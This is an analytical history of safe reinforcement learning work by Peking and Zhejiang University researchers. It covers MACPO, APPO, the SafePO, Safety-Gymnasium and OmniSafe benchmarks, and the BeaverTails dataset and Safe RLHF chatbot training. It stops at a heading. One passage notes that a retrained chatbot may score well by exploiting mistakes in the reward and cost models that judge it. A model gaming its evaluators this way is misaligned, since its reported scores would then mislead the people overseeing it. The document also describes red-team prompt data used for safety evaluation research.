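Researchers had no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so Gu and colleagues added hazards to Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots on which HATRPO had done well. Each agent still controls part of one robot's body. For the main tests, they divided each of three robots among agents in three ways, which made nine tasks.

| Robot | When a step has a cost of 1 | Cost limit |
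|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | The robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant, a chain of ant-like segments | The same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | The robot is within 9 metres of a moving bomb | 5 |

The researchers compared two new methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, using five random seeds for each. Both new methods quickly brought their costs down to about zero, MACPO more steadily, while the other three exceeded the limits by a wide margin. The new methods' starting policies were outside the limits, so the theorem did not cover these runs, but the result is evidence that the recovery step works in practice.

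MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and both often beat IPPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian also beat MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither method earned more than HAPPO on any task, which is unsurprising because HAPPO was not constrained to avoid walls.

The safety comparison shows that the constraints had an effect, but not that MACPO is better than other ways of imposing constraints, because none of the three rival algorithms took safety into account. A comparison with ordinary CPO, using one policy for the whole robot, would have shown how much safety or reward is lost when several agents share control. This was possible because the agents all control parts of the same robot.

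Gu and colleagues posted videos of a harder ManyAgent Ant task, set in a corridor with folded walls, in which MACPO is safe but MAPPO-Lagrangian is not. This fits their distinction between hard and soft constraints, though a few videos can't establish how often either method fails. They also tested both methods on simulated robot arms that had to insert a peg into a hole without touching a forbidden area. Both had safety costs close to zero, far below the limit of 30.

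The journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2023), added a third set of tasks in the Isaac Gym simulator. Its abstract describes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as approximations to the theoretical solution. However, the highlights published with it state that MACPO guarantees both safety and steady improvement, though those guarantees apply only to the exact procedure. Gu later worked on real robots in *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control* (Gu, Huang and colleagues), without Yang as a co-author.

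### Augmented PPO and the lagging multiplier

The Zhejiang researchers focused more on λ itself. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dai, Ji and colleagues tried to fix the delay between a rise in cost and the resulting change in λ.

The warehouse robot example shows the delay. The robot has a cost limit of 2, a fast policy with a cost of 4 and a slow policy with a cost of 1. The fast policy scores higher until λ passes 4/3. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.2 after each fast run, the robot makes seven runs at twice the cost limit before it switches to the slow policy.

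A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, which adds an error in the other direction. λ rises for as long as the cost is over the limit, so it is too high by the time the cost has come down. The robot then drives more slowly than it needs to until λ falls, then speeds up and breaks the limit again. Dai and colleagues found that ordinary multiplier methods swung around the cost limit in this way, with λ visibly trailing the cost.

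#### Adding a quadratic penalty

Augmented PPO (APPO) keeps λ and adds a penalty that responds immediately. If φ is the new policy's estimated cost minus the cost limit, the algorithm subtracts

λ × φ + (σ/2) × φ²

from the estimated reward gain, where σ is a positive number, the penalty factor. The effective weight on cost is then λ + σφ. With λ at 1, σ at 2 and a limit of 2, the weight is 1 when the cost is exactly at the limit and 3 when the cost is 3. It responds before λ has changed at all. The weight falls as the cost drops below the limit and reaches zero at a cost of 1.5, below which the algorithm holds the whole term constant. So the penalty starts to act slightly before the robot reaches its limit.

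After each policy update, λ becomes λ + σφ, or zero if that sum is negative. The algorithm increases σ when violations remain large. It uses PPO-style clipping for its estimates of both reward and cost, so it needs only first derivatives.

Without λ, the penalty would still leave some excess cost. The warehouse robot gains 4/3 of a point of reward for each extra point of cost, so a purely quadratic penalty stops it only when σφ reaches 4/3. The robot would exceed the limit by about 0.67 with σ at 2 and by about 0.13 with σ at 10, and no finite σ would remove the excess completely. Once λ reaches 4/3, however, the robot gains nothing by exceeding the limit, whatever the value of σ.

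Dai and colleagues proved more generally that, for any σ above some finite threshold, the augmented problem has the same best policies as the constrained problem at each update. That constrained problem relies on estimates from the old policy, so the theorem does not rule out violations caused by bad estimates.

#### Results on eight tasks

The researchers tested APPO on four kinds of task, each with two types of robot. "Run" has a speed limit of half an unconstrained PPO agent's speed, and "Circle" has a safe zone that the robot must not leave. In "Goal" and "Button", the robot must reach targets while avoiding traps and obstacles. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost, for four of the eight combinations. PDO is an ordinary multiplier method, and CPPO-PID adjusts λ with a technique from control engineering.

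| Task and cost limit | APPO | PDO | CPPO-PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run, 103.12 | 1062.9 / 102.2 | 997.5 / 80.9 | 1038.6 / 100.8 | 1024.1 / 101.1 |
| Humanoid Run, 20.14 | 4989.2 / 18.8 | 4953.5 / 13.7 | 4989.8 / 16.6 | 4963.8 / 19.7 |
| Point Goal, 25 | 23.6 / 24.3 | 16.2 / 22.2 | 11.3 / 24.8 | 26.6 / 89.4 |
| Car Button, 25 | 2.2 / 23.9 | 1.8 / 23.9 | 1.0 / 20.7 | 15.2 / 154.6 |

Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, APPO earned or tied for the highest reward on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, Humanoid Run, CPPO-PID was ahead by 0.6 points out of almost 5,000. CPO, which MACPO builds on, earned high rewards on the Goal and Button tasks by incurring costs several times the limits.

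APPO's lead over the best multiplier method was often small compared with the uncertainty. On Car Button, its reward was 2.2 ± 2.4 and its cost was 23.9 ± 52.3 (95 per cent confidence intervals). There is stronger evidence that APPO trains more steadily. On Ant Run, its cost settled close to the limit while the costs of three multiplier methods oscillated, and it also settled close to limits of 60 and 140. When the researchers removed λ and left only the quadratic penalty, APPO controlled the cost less well, as the theory predicts.

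The paper is about robots and does not mention language models. It says that constrained Markov decision processes do not yet provide the safety that machines need when working with people, and it lists the study of stricter safety criteria as future work.

### From Zhejiang to Yang's group

Yaodong Yang did not co-write the APPO paper. Dai, Ji, Qian Zheng and Gang Pan listed a brain-machine intelligence laboratory at Zhejiang University as their affiliation. The remaining author, Long Yang, was at Peking University's School of Artificial Intelligence and is the most likely link between the two groups.

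In February 2022, Long Yang, Ji and colleagues, including Dai and Pan but not Yaodong Yang, released *CUP*, a paper presenting a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. According to a footnote, Long Yang did part of the work while studying at Zhejiang and had since moved to Peking University. By September the paper had a new title, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), and listed Yaodong Yang as an author. He had therefore begun working with Dai and Ji by September 2022, well before the group released any work on language models.

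CUP handles cost limits in two steps. It first updates the policy to increase reward, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy, but the result may break the limit. It then projects the result back by searching for a nearby policy that satisfies the limit. Like APPO, CUP avoids the second derivatives that CPO needs. Long Yang and colleagues also extended CPO's theoretical bounds to a common way of estimating advantages from noisy data.

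Long Yang also co-authored the 2023 journal version of MACPO with Gu and Yaodong Yang. No source describes an introduction, but he probably played a part in one, since he had studied at Zhejiang with the people who wrote CUP and then worked at the same university as Yaodong Yang.

Jiaming Ji writes on his homepage that he worked with Pan at Zhejiang before his doctorate, on brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired computing, and that his own research began with safe reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the page, with news up to February 2024, describes him as a first-year doctoral student under Yaodong Yang, which suggests that he enrolled in autumn 2023.

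But he was working with Yang before then. On the same page, he writes that "we" released the first Safe RLHF software in May 2023. He also lists a win in the 2022 MyoChallenge, a dexterous manipulation contest, and the Berggruen Institute's profile of Yang credits that year's win to Yang's team. So Ji was probably working with the team by late 2022, about a year before he became Yang's student.

Dai's path is less clear, partly because he has published under two names. The Safe RLHF paper lists him as Josef Dai, which the ACL Anthology's page for Juntao Dai gives as an alternative name. His Hugging Face profile, *Juntao Dai*, lists him as a member of PKU-Alignment but doesn't include the date he joined. In April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025) described him as a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Yang is chief scientist for the safety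 of language models.

He may have kept some ties to Zhejiang throughout. According to dblp, he published a paper on RLHF at ICLR 2025 with both Yaodong Yang and Gang Pan.

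## Benchmarks and software for safe reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, researchers had many algorithms for keeping a robot within a safety limit, but the usual software for comparing them was out of date. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, now working with Dai and Ji, responded with three connected projects. Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) is a collection of algorithms, Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks for testing them, and OmniSafe is a larger library for building new ones. Safe RLHF has eight authors, six of whom also worked on OmniSafe.

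### Replacing OpenAI's Safety Gym

The standard tasks came from Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam (first author on CPO) and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. Its simulated robots have to reach targets while avoiding hazards. OpenAI also released a companion package, safety-starter-agents, with four algorithms to try on the tasks.

Safety Gym was widely used but unmaintained, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation*. It relied on mujoco-py, which links Python to the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, point out that mujoco-py received no updates after 2021. Safety Gym also needed an old version of a basic numerical library, which caused errors. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, note that OpenAI never updated Safety Gym's companion package, which was built on a version of TensorFlow that had been obsolete for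 years.

Some of the faults affected the experiments themselves. One of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors could not detect low-lying objects. By default, the software also recorded a cost of either 0 or 1 at each step, so a robot that hit a vase hard received no higher cost than one that nudged it.

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's three robots and many of its tasks, but connects to MuJoCo directly. It adds two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", along with camera-based and multi-agent tasks.

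SafePO is the oldest of the three projects. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its code repository to 5 June 2022 (*Safe Policy Optimization*) and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks to 27 January 2023 (*Safety-Gymnasium*). The October 2023 paper presents the two together. SafePO contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file so that a researcher can check it against the paper that proposed it. OmniSafe appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

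### A small robot among hazards

In the task SafetyPointGoal1, a simple robot called Point drives around a flat area to reach a goal. It has two controls, one for moving forwards or backwards and one for turning. Its own sensors provide 12 numbers, three each for acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field.

The robot also gets 48 readings from a simulated lidar, which detects surrounding objects. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* lists 16 readings each for the goal, hazards and vases, all with a range of 3 units. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* describes such observations as local, because the robot never receives a map. In this task, though, the software places everything in a square only 3 units wide, so the lidar covers most of it.

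At each step the robot earns

reward = β × (previous distance to the goal − present distance)

where β is a fixed scale. It gains by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by backing away, so driving back and forth earns nothing. Reaching the goal brings a bonus, after which the goal moves somewhere else. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The area contains eight hazards, which are zones on the ground that the robot can drive through. Doing so is often the quickest way to the goal, but each step inside a hazard incurs a cost. There is also a vase, but hitting it incurs no cost at this level of difficulty. The next level has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase does incur a cost.

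The cost limit is an average of 25 per episode. How long this lets the robot stay inside hazards depends on how the software calculates cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* gives a formula in which the cost rises towards the centre of a hazard. But the average costs for navigation tasks in the OmniSafe preprint are multiples of 0.02, which would result from averaging whole-number costs over 50 episodes. The experiments therefore probably used costs of 0 or 1 per step, the same simplification that the group criticised in Safety Gym. If so, the limit lets the robot spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards.

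### PPO-Lagrangian as a loop

PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag, is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. It is the single-agent relative of MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its training repeats four steps.

The robot first collects data by following its current policy for 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes. The algorithm then averages the total cost of each episode. Unlike the theory, it doesn't discount later costs, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

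Suppose the average is 48, which is about what ordinary PPO incurs on this task. The third step is to adjust λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial, gives the rule as

new λ = max(λ + η × (average cost − cost limit), 0)

where η is the learning rate. In SafePO, λ starts at 0.001 and η is 0.035, so an excess of 23 would raise λ to about 0.81. In practice λ rises much more slowly at first. SafePO applies the update through Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent ones. The first increase is therefore about 0.035 whether the excess is 23 or 230. At that pace, λ would need about 29 rounds to reach 1.

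The last step is to update the policy. One network estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and another estimates how much cost will follow. From these the algorithm calculates a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every recorded action, and combines them into

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

PPO's clipped objective then uses this number in place of the usual advantage. As with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a rise in λ can make training discourage an action it used to encourage, such as a shortcut across a hazard. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the number's sign, but it keeps the number from growing without limit as λ rises. When λ is very large, the policy learns almost entirely from cost.

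The robot then collects new data and the loop starts again. The tutorial's example runs for 10 million steps, or 500 rounds. Its text puts the policy update before the change in λ, but the OmniSafe source code changes λ first, so each new cost measurement affects the next policy update.

The tutorial lists the need for different settings on different tasks among the method's problems. The robot may earn little reward if λ starts too high or rises too fast, and it may break the limit if λ starts too low or rises too slowly.

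### What the benchmark found

Ji and colleagues ran SafePO's algorithms on 54 tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. Forty were single-robot navigation tasks such as the one above. In the other 14, simulated walkers, runners and swimmers had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Several agents shared control of one body in eight of these 14 tasks.

The table gives average reward, then average cost, for five of the single-robot tasks. PPO does not use the costs. TRPO-Lag combines TRPO with the same multiplier as PPO-Lag, and CPPO-PID adjusts λ using the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the cost's rate of change. "Doggo" is a four-legged robot.

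| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26.32 / 48.20 | 12.46 / 37.62 | 18.99 / 22.87 | 8.15 / 26.31 | 20.52 / 27.44 |
| Car Goal 1 | 32.57 / 58.91 | 14.57 / 9.84 | 27.49 / 27.28 | 1.00 / 61.71 | 26.23 / 40.71 |
| Doggo Goal 2 | 42.04 / 123.30 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Racecar Button 1 | 8.48 / 343.15 | −0.05 / 48.55 | −0.18 / 44.25 | −1.37 / 51.57 | 0.02 / 60.95 |
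| Humanoid Velocity | 9117.61 / 959.76 | 6586.70 / 18.95 | 6552.06 / 59.85 | 6620.69 / 0.00 | 6486.40 / 0.22 |

On Point Goal 1, PPO-Lag earned less than half of PPO's reward and still exceeded the cost limit by half. TRPO-Lag used the same starting value and learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier λ, but stayed within the limit and kept 72 per cent of the reward. A multiplier could therefore work on this task, but the outcome depended heavily on the policy update method.

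On Doggo Goal 2, all eight safe algorithms met the cost limit, with an average cost below 4, but none got a reward above 0.28, compared with 42.04 for PPO. A robot that hardly approaches its goals is unlikely to enter a hazard, but it isn't useful either. On Racecar Button 1, where the robot has to press the right button and avoid moving objects, all eight algorithms lost nearly all the reward and still exceeded the cost limit.

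The speed-limit tasks were much easier. On the six with a single agent, PPO-Lag's costs were 98 per cent lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45 per cent lower. The safe algorithms met the cost limit in 44 of 48 results on these tasks, although Ji and colleagues write that they always did. The largest violation was TRPO-Lag's cost of 59.85 on Humanoid Velocity. They attribute the wider spread of results on navigation tasks to randomness, since the robot faces a new layout of hazards and goals each time.

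#### Multipliers against constrained steps

Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lag's cost swung around the limit more than CPO's during training, spending more time both far above and far below it. This is expected given the delay in λ. Yet PPO-Lag was safer in the final results, where its average cost exceeded the limit on 15 of the 40 navigation tasks, compared with 25 for CPO. CPO relies on approximations that can produce bad updates, as Ji and colleagues note, so its steadier training did not ensure a safe final cost.

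Results were similar for teams. MACPO, the group's multi-agent version of CPO, exceeded the cost limit on four of the eight team tasks, though never by more than 7.5. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only once, but by a wide margin, with a cost of 59.73 on a swimming task. It also achieved higher reward than MACPO on five of the eight tasks. These results suggest that MACPO's harder constraints do not make it the safer choice. HAPPO, which ignores cost, achieved higher reward than MAPPO on all eight tasks, consistent with the group's earlier experiments.

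Ji and colleagues reported that the PID version of the multiplier spent less time far above the cost limit than PPO-Lag did. On Car Goal 1, however, its cost was slightly higher than that of unconstrained PPO, and its reward was only about 3 per cent of PPO's.

#### The same algorithm in different software

Some apparent differences between algorithms may come from the software used to run them. On Point Goal 1, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 37.62 in SafePO but 25.80 in the OmniSafe preprint. The OmniSafe figure has a standard deviation of 34.99, so some evaluations could have had costs far above the limit even though the average was near it.

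OpenAI's old version of PPO-Lag did even better, keeping 66 per cent of PPO's reward on this task with a safety cost of about 19, whereas SafePO's version kept 47 per cent. The old version also stayed within the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, compared with two for SafePO's. SafePO did better on most of the speed-limit tasks.

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms existing software. They support this with a single score, average reward divided by average cost, which is 0.64 for SafePO's PPO-Lag and 0.41 for OpenAI's. This score is a poor fit for a constrained Markov decision process, where the aim is to maximize reward while keeping cost within a limit. An algorithm already within the limit can double its score by cutting its cost from 20 to 10 at the same reward, without solving the stated problem any better.

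### Reusable parts in OmniSafe

SafePO's code is easy to read one algorithm at a time, while OmniSafe's parts are designed to be recombined. The OmniSafe preprint lists 33 algorithms, including CPO and CUP but not Augmented PPO. Some learn from stored data alone, and others learn a model of the environment and plan with it.

PPO-Lag illustrates the design. It reuses the existing PPO code, but updates λ before each policy update and replaces the reward advantage with the combined score. The multiplier is a separate module that needs only a measured cost, a limit and a few settings. OmniSafe attaches it to six reinforcement learning algorithms, including TRPO and three that reuse old data.

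Another part, the Adapter, sits between the algorithm and the environment. Ji, Zhou and colleagues explain in the journal version of *OmniSafe* (2024) that swapping the Adapter can change how the problem is formulated. For example, a researcher can switch from an ordinary constrained Markov decision process to Sauté, a method that adds safety information to the state, without rewriting the rest of the program. Another layer, the Wrapper, handles routine jobs such as rescaling the robot's actions.

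These parts don't depend on what the cost measures. The multiplier module works the same way whether the cost counts steps inside a hazard or steps over a speed limit. In all the experiments, though, the simulator calculates the cost exactly, so no one has to judge whether the robot did harm.

### Robot hands and the PKU-MARL account

The group's other projects at the time were also about robots. Bi-DexHands, the software used in the 2022 work on pairs of robot hands, simulates hands with 20 controllable joints each. Safety-Gymnasium turned it into a safety test in which one hand throws an object to the other. The test counts a violation whenever a forefinger joint bends more than 10 degrees to either side, half its normal range. A related platform, *ReDMan*, applies safe reinforcement learning to tasks such as the block-stacking game Jenga. Yang's team won the MyoChallenge at the NeurIPS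 conference in 2022.

Bi-DexHands is hosted on GitHub under the account PKU-MARL, where "MARL" stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 30 March 2022. SafePO now belongs to the PKU-Alignment account, but it was once under PKU-MARL, since Ecosyste.ms gives its previous name as "pku-marl/safe-policy-optimization". At some point it also appeared under a third account, OmniSafeAI, where kandi's *Safe-Policy-Optimization* lists it.

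SafePO's change of account is direct evidence that the alignment group inherited software from the multi-agent team. It doesn't show whether Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe also started under PKU-MARL. It is also weak evidence about the group's ideas, because a team can rename or reorganise its pages without changing its research.

The papers are a better guide to when language models became part of this work. The OmniSafe preprint of May 2023 already describes the aim of safe reinforcement learning as aligning agents with "harmless intentions", but its example of what could go wrong is a self-driving car that prioritizes speed over safety. By October, the introduction to the Safety-Gymnasium paper also mentions reducing the toxicity of language models, and cites BeaverTails and Safe RLHF as evidence that safe reinforcement learning can do this.

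## The turn to language models and the BeaverTails dataset, 2023

Yaodong Yang's group had begun working on language models by April 2023. Ji, Liu and colleagues report in *BeaverTails* (2023) that the group's researchers talked almost daily that spring with a data-labelling company about how to judge chatbot answers. As recently as December 2022, the university's page on Yang's multi-agent research had listed nothing about alignment.

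The name PKU-Alignment was in use by 16 May 2023, when Ji and colleagues gave a web address for OmniSafe's code that included it. The new name therefore appeared on a library for safe reinforcement learning before the group had published a paper on language models. The group released its first chatbot, Beaver, the same month and BeaverTails in July. In December, SCAI's profile of Yang listed value alignment as one of PAIR Lab's three main concerns, along with decision making and strategic interactions.

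The people hardly changed when the group turned to language models. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun, Mickel Liu and Yaodong Yang all co-wrote OmniSafe (May), BeaverTails (July), a report on the language model Baichuan 2 (September) and Safe RLHF (October). Safe RLHF had two other authors, Xinbo Xu and Yizhou Wang. In 2022, Wang had already written a paper with Pan, Liu and Yang on MATE, a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

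### Beaver and the claim to be first in China

Beaver is a retrained version of Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's language model LLaMA. A Chinese technology outlet, Jiqizhixin (机器之心), announced it in *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023), an article reposted on 20 May. In one of the article's examples, a user has stolen a necklace and wants to hide from the police. Alpaca advises the user to destroy the evidence and move away, while Beaver advises confessing. GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to rate Beaver's answers as safer than Alpaca's.

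The article gives two reasons for the project. First, outsiders knew little about how companies ran repeated rounds of RLHF, because the companies kept their data and models private. Second, the team had experience with constraints in reinforcement learning, for which the article cites MACPO and OmniSafe. It describes safe reinforcement learning as closely related to the safety of language models, publicly linking the group's robot work to its chatbot work five months before the Safe RLHF paper.

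Some of the article's other claims are too strong. It calls MACPO the first algorithm for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, but CMIX and Safe Dec-PG already existed. It also describes the group's release as the first 10,000 entries of a million-entry dataset, but in July Ji and colleagues were still describing a million rankings as their next milestone.

Yang gives a similar account of the turn in lecture slides, which state that the group reproduced RLHF within three months of GPT-4, before anyone else in China, and then worked with the Chinese company Baichuan. The timing is right, since OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Beaver was out by 20 May. But the claim to be first is doubtful, because Tsinghua University's ChatGLM-6B and Baidu's ERNIE Bot both appeared in March, and their developers said they had used RLHF.

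Jiqizhixin made a narrower claim in its headline, calling Beaver China's first *reproducible* RLHF benchmark. This is more plausible because the group released data that other researchers could use to repeat the work. Under either claim, the group reproduced a training method that OpenAI had described in 2022, not GPT-4 itself.

### Questions and answers in BeaverTails

Very little of the raw material in BeaverTails came from the group's earlier research. The questions came from two existing collections, Anthropic's record of people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and a Chinese collection called Safety-Prompts. The list of harms drew mainly on earlier studies of language models, including Anthropic's.

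For the first release of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues used 7,774 questions from a pool of 28,133. Alpaca-7B wrote several answers to each, usually three, at a temperature of 1.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and a high setting makes the answers more varied. This produced 30,207 question-answer pairs, with answers averaging 61 words. A later version of the paper reports 333,963 pairs.

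Annotators gave each pair a safety label by checking it against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
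- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. About 43 per cent of the pairs were safe and 57 per cent unsafe.

The label applies to the question and answer together. A question about hiding from the police is harmful by itself, but the pair is safe if the answer advises the user to confess. If a user makes an antisemitic claim and the chatbot merely agrees, the pair is unsafe because the answer doesn't challenge the claim.

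The labels give little information about whether an answer is true, because the guidelines explicitly left out honesty, one part of the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard, except where an error could affect safety, law or morality. In one of their examples, a chatbot asked what happened on January 6th describes a Ukrainian presidential election, and the question-answer pair still counts as safe. An answer stating that 4,000 milligrams of salt is safe to eat, however, counts as unsafe.

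### Two rankings of the same answers

After labelling the pairs, annotators ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This produced 30,144 comparisons of each kind. Anthropic had already released human preference data on both qualities in 2022, but Ji and colleagues believed theirs was the first dataset to rank answers on each quality separately.

They illustrate the difference with a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. Suppose a chatbot gives three answers:

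| Answer | Safety label | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, accurate instructions | Unsafe | 1 | 3 |
| B: a vague outline that nobody could follow | Unsafe | 2 | 2 |
| C: a refusal, with advice on treatment for addiction | Safe | 3 | 1 |

Under the guidelines, law and morality have no bearing on helpfulness and "what is important is to get the job done", so the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one, and a refusal that includes advice ranks above one that doesn't.

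With only one ranking, annotators would have to decide how much safety matters. If half of them preferred A, the recipe, and half preferred C, the refusal, a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn to score the two equally, and training would not favour the refusal. With two rankings, a reward model can learn that A is more helpful while a separate cost model learns that it is more harmful. Whoever designs the training, rather than the annotators, then decides how to trade helpfulness against harm.

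### Teaching the annotators

A contractor, AIJet Data, selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. All had at least a college education, had passed an English test, and had matched the researchers' answers at least 90 per cent of the time on a trial task. They earned an estimated 7.02 to 9.09 US dollars an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of 3.55.

The researchers rejected every batch of annotations in the first two weeks. At the time, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question. Two recurring questions were whether an incorrect answer was also harmful and how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control.

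The solution was to label each of the 14 categories yes or no before ranking. Ji and colleagues report that this change raised agreement by about 15 per cent. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent. The researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch and required 90 per cent agreement to accept it.

These percentages measure how often the annotators agreed with the researchers, not with each other. They are good evidence that the annotators learned the researchers' standards, but they can't show that other people would share them.

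Some of the standards are debatable. The guidelines include encouraging users to take part in demonstrations in the violence category, with no exception for peaceful ones. They call for neutral answers about the US president or the Chinese government and classify strong opinions on such subjects as unsafe. They also treat some political judgments as settled, such as that Hitler was a bad person. Every dataset of this kind requires such choices, but a model trained on this one will learn the choices of a particular team in Beijing.

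Ji and colleagues partly concede this. They write that the annotators tried to apply "universal values", but that their similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. They planned to recruit more widely through the online platforms Amazon MTurk and Upwork.

The BeaverTails paper also acknowledges problems with its categories, which may miss some harms and overlap on others. Hate speech and discrimination, for instance, have a correlation of 0.41. Child abuse and animal abuse have few examples, so a model has less chance to learn them.

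### Using the labels to filter answers

Ji and colleagues first used the data to train a moderation model, which decides whether a question-answer pair is safe. Ordinary filters often block a harmful question outright, but because this model judges the question and answer together, a chatbot can write several answers and show the user one that passes.

To test the model, the researchers wrote ten questions for each of the 14 categories and put them to four chatbots, producing 560 question-answer pairs. They compared the model's decisions on these pairs with those of human judges, GPT-4 and two widely used filters, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API.

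OpenAI's filter flagged none of Alpaca's answers about terrorism, privacy violations, or drugs and weapons, although the humans, GPT-4 and the new model each rated at least half of them harmful. It also flagged some harmless answers about sexual content, one of GPT-3.5's ten and two of Vicuna-7B's. Google's filter was highly sensitive to particular words, and adding harmless text to an answer lowered the answer's harm scores.

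The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 14 categories they had used to label the training data, whereas OpenAI's filter was built around a narrower list of harms. Each category also has only ten questions, so one or two answers can change a result considerably.

### The first fine-tuning results

The second use was to retrain Alpaca-7B with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a positive cost indicates a harmful answer and a negative cost a harmless one. Ji and colleagues tried two versions of PPO. One subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, λ = 1. The other was PPO-Lag, which the group had used in its robot benchmarks and which has an adjustable λ.

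| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before retraining | −17.50 | 1.04 |
| PPO with λ fixed at 1 | −8.44 | −0.80 |
| PPO-Lag | −24.93 | −10.25 |

Ji and colleagues point out that PPO-Lag had the lowest cost and the fixed weight the highest reward. But PPO-Lag made the model less helpful than it had been before retraining, as measured by the reward model, while the fixed weight improved both scores. If the aim was an average cost just below zero, the fixed weight achieved it with far more reward, and PPO-Lag reduced helpfulness for safety that the limit did not require. This resembles the overshooting that Dai and Ji had observed in robots when λ lagged behind the cost.

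The table is weak evidence about either method because the networks that scored the finished models were also used to train them. A chatbot can get a good score by exploiting a network's mistakes, and these averages would not show whether this had happened.

The model retrained with PPO-Lag still failed in some cases. At a temperature of 1.0, it recommended intimidation when asked how a mafia boss keeps up a good public image, and it gave dangerous advice about self-harm. Ji and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.001 made its answers much safer. At that setting, the model almost always produces its most likely next word, so it may have given fewer unsafe answers while keeping the tendency to give them.

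Other researchers soon found the separate rankings useful. In October, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) described experiments that used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails to train models for different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. In some experiments, the Peking University group's reward and cost models replaced human judgement. Citations continued into September 2026, when *Suan* (2026) cited BeaverTails and *PoEM* (2026) cited its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF.

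### The work with Baichuan

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) confirms the collaboration mentioned in Yang's slides. It introduced two language models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and seven of its authors were from Peking University. All seven had also worked on OmniSafe. (The first author, Aiyuan Yang, is a different person from Yaodong Yang.) The authors are listed alphabetically, and the report does not specify what the Peking researchers did.

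For the safety training, ten experts guided 50 outsourced annotators, who produced 200,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. To fix specific weaknesses, the developers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. After that they used PPO, with a single reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

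This differs from BeaverTails, which uses separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Baichuan 2 report mentions no cost model, cost limit or Lagrange multiplier, so there is no sign that Baichuan 2 used constraints, although the researchers had worked on them. The developers may have had practical reasons, since a separate cost model requires more labelling and another large network to run during training.

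The influence of BeaverTails is clearer in how Baichuan 2 was tested. Baichuan's developers say the dataset inspired their own safety test, which has 70,000 prompts in seven categories. The larger Baichuan 2 chat model had an average safety score of 97.5 per cent. The highest-scoring model from another developer, Vicuna-13B, had 93.6 per cent.

Nearly all of that lead came from one category, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan 2 scored 87.1 per cent and Vicuna 61.0. Across the other six categories, Baichuan 2 averaged about 99.1 per cent and Vicuna about 98.9. Baichuan's developers wrote the test, so the gap may partly reflect their view of how a chatbot should discuss sensitive topics.

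### PKU-SafeRLHF, the 2024 successor

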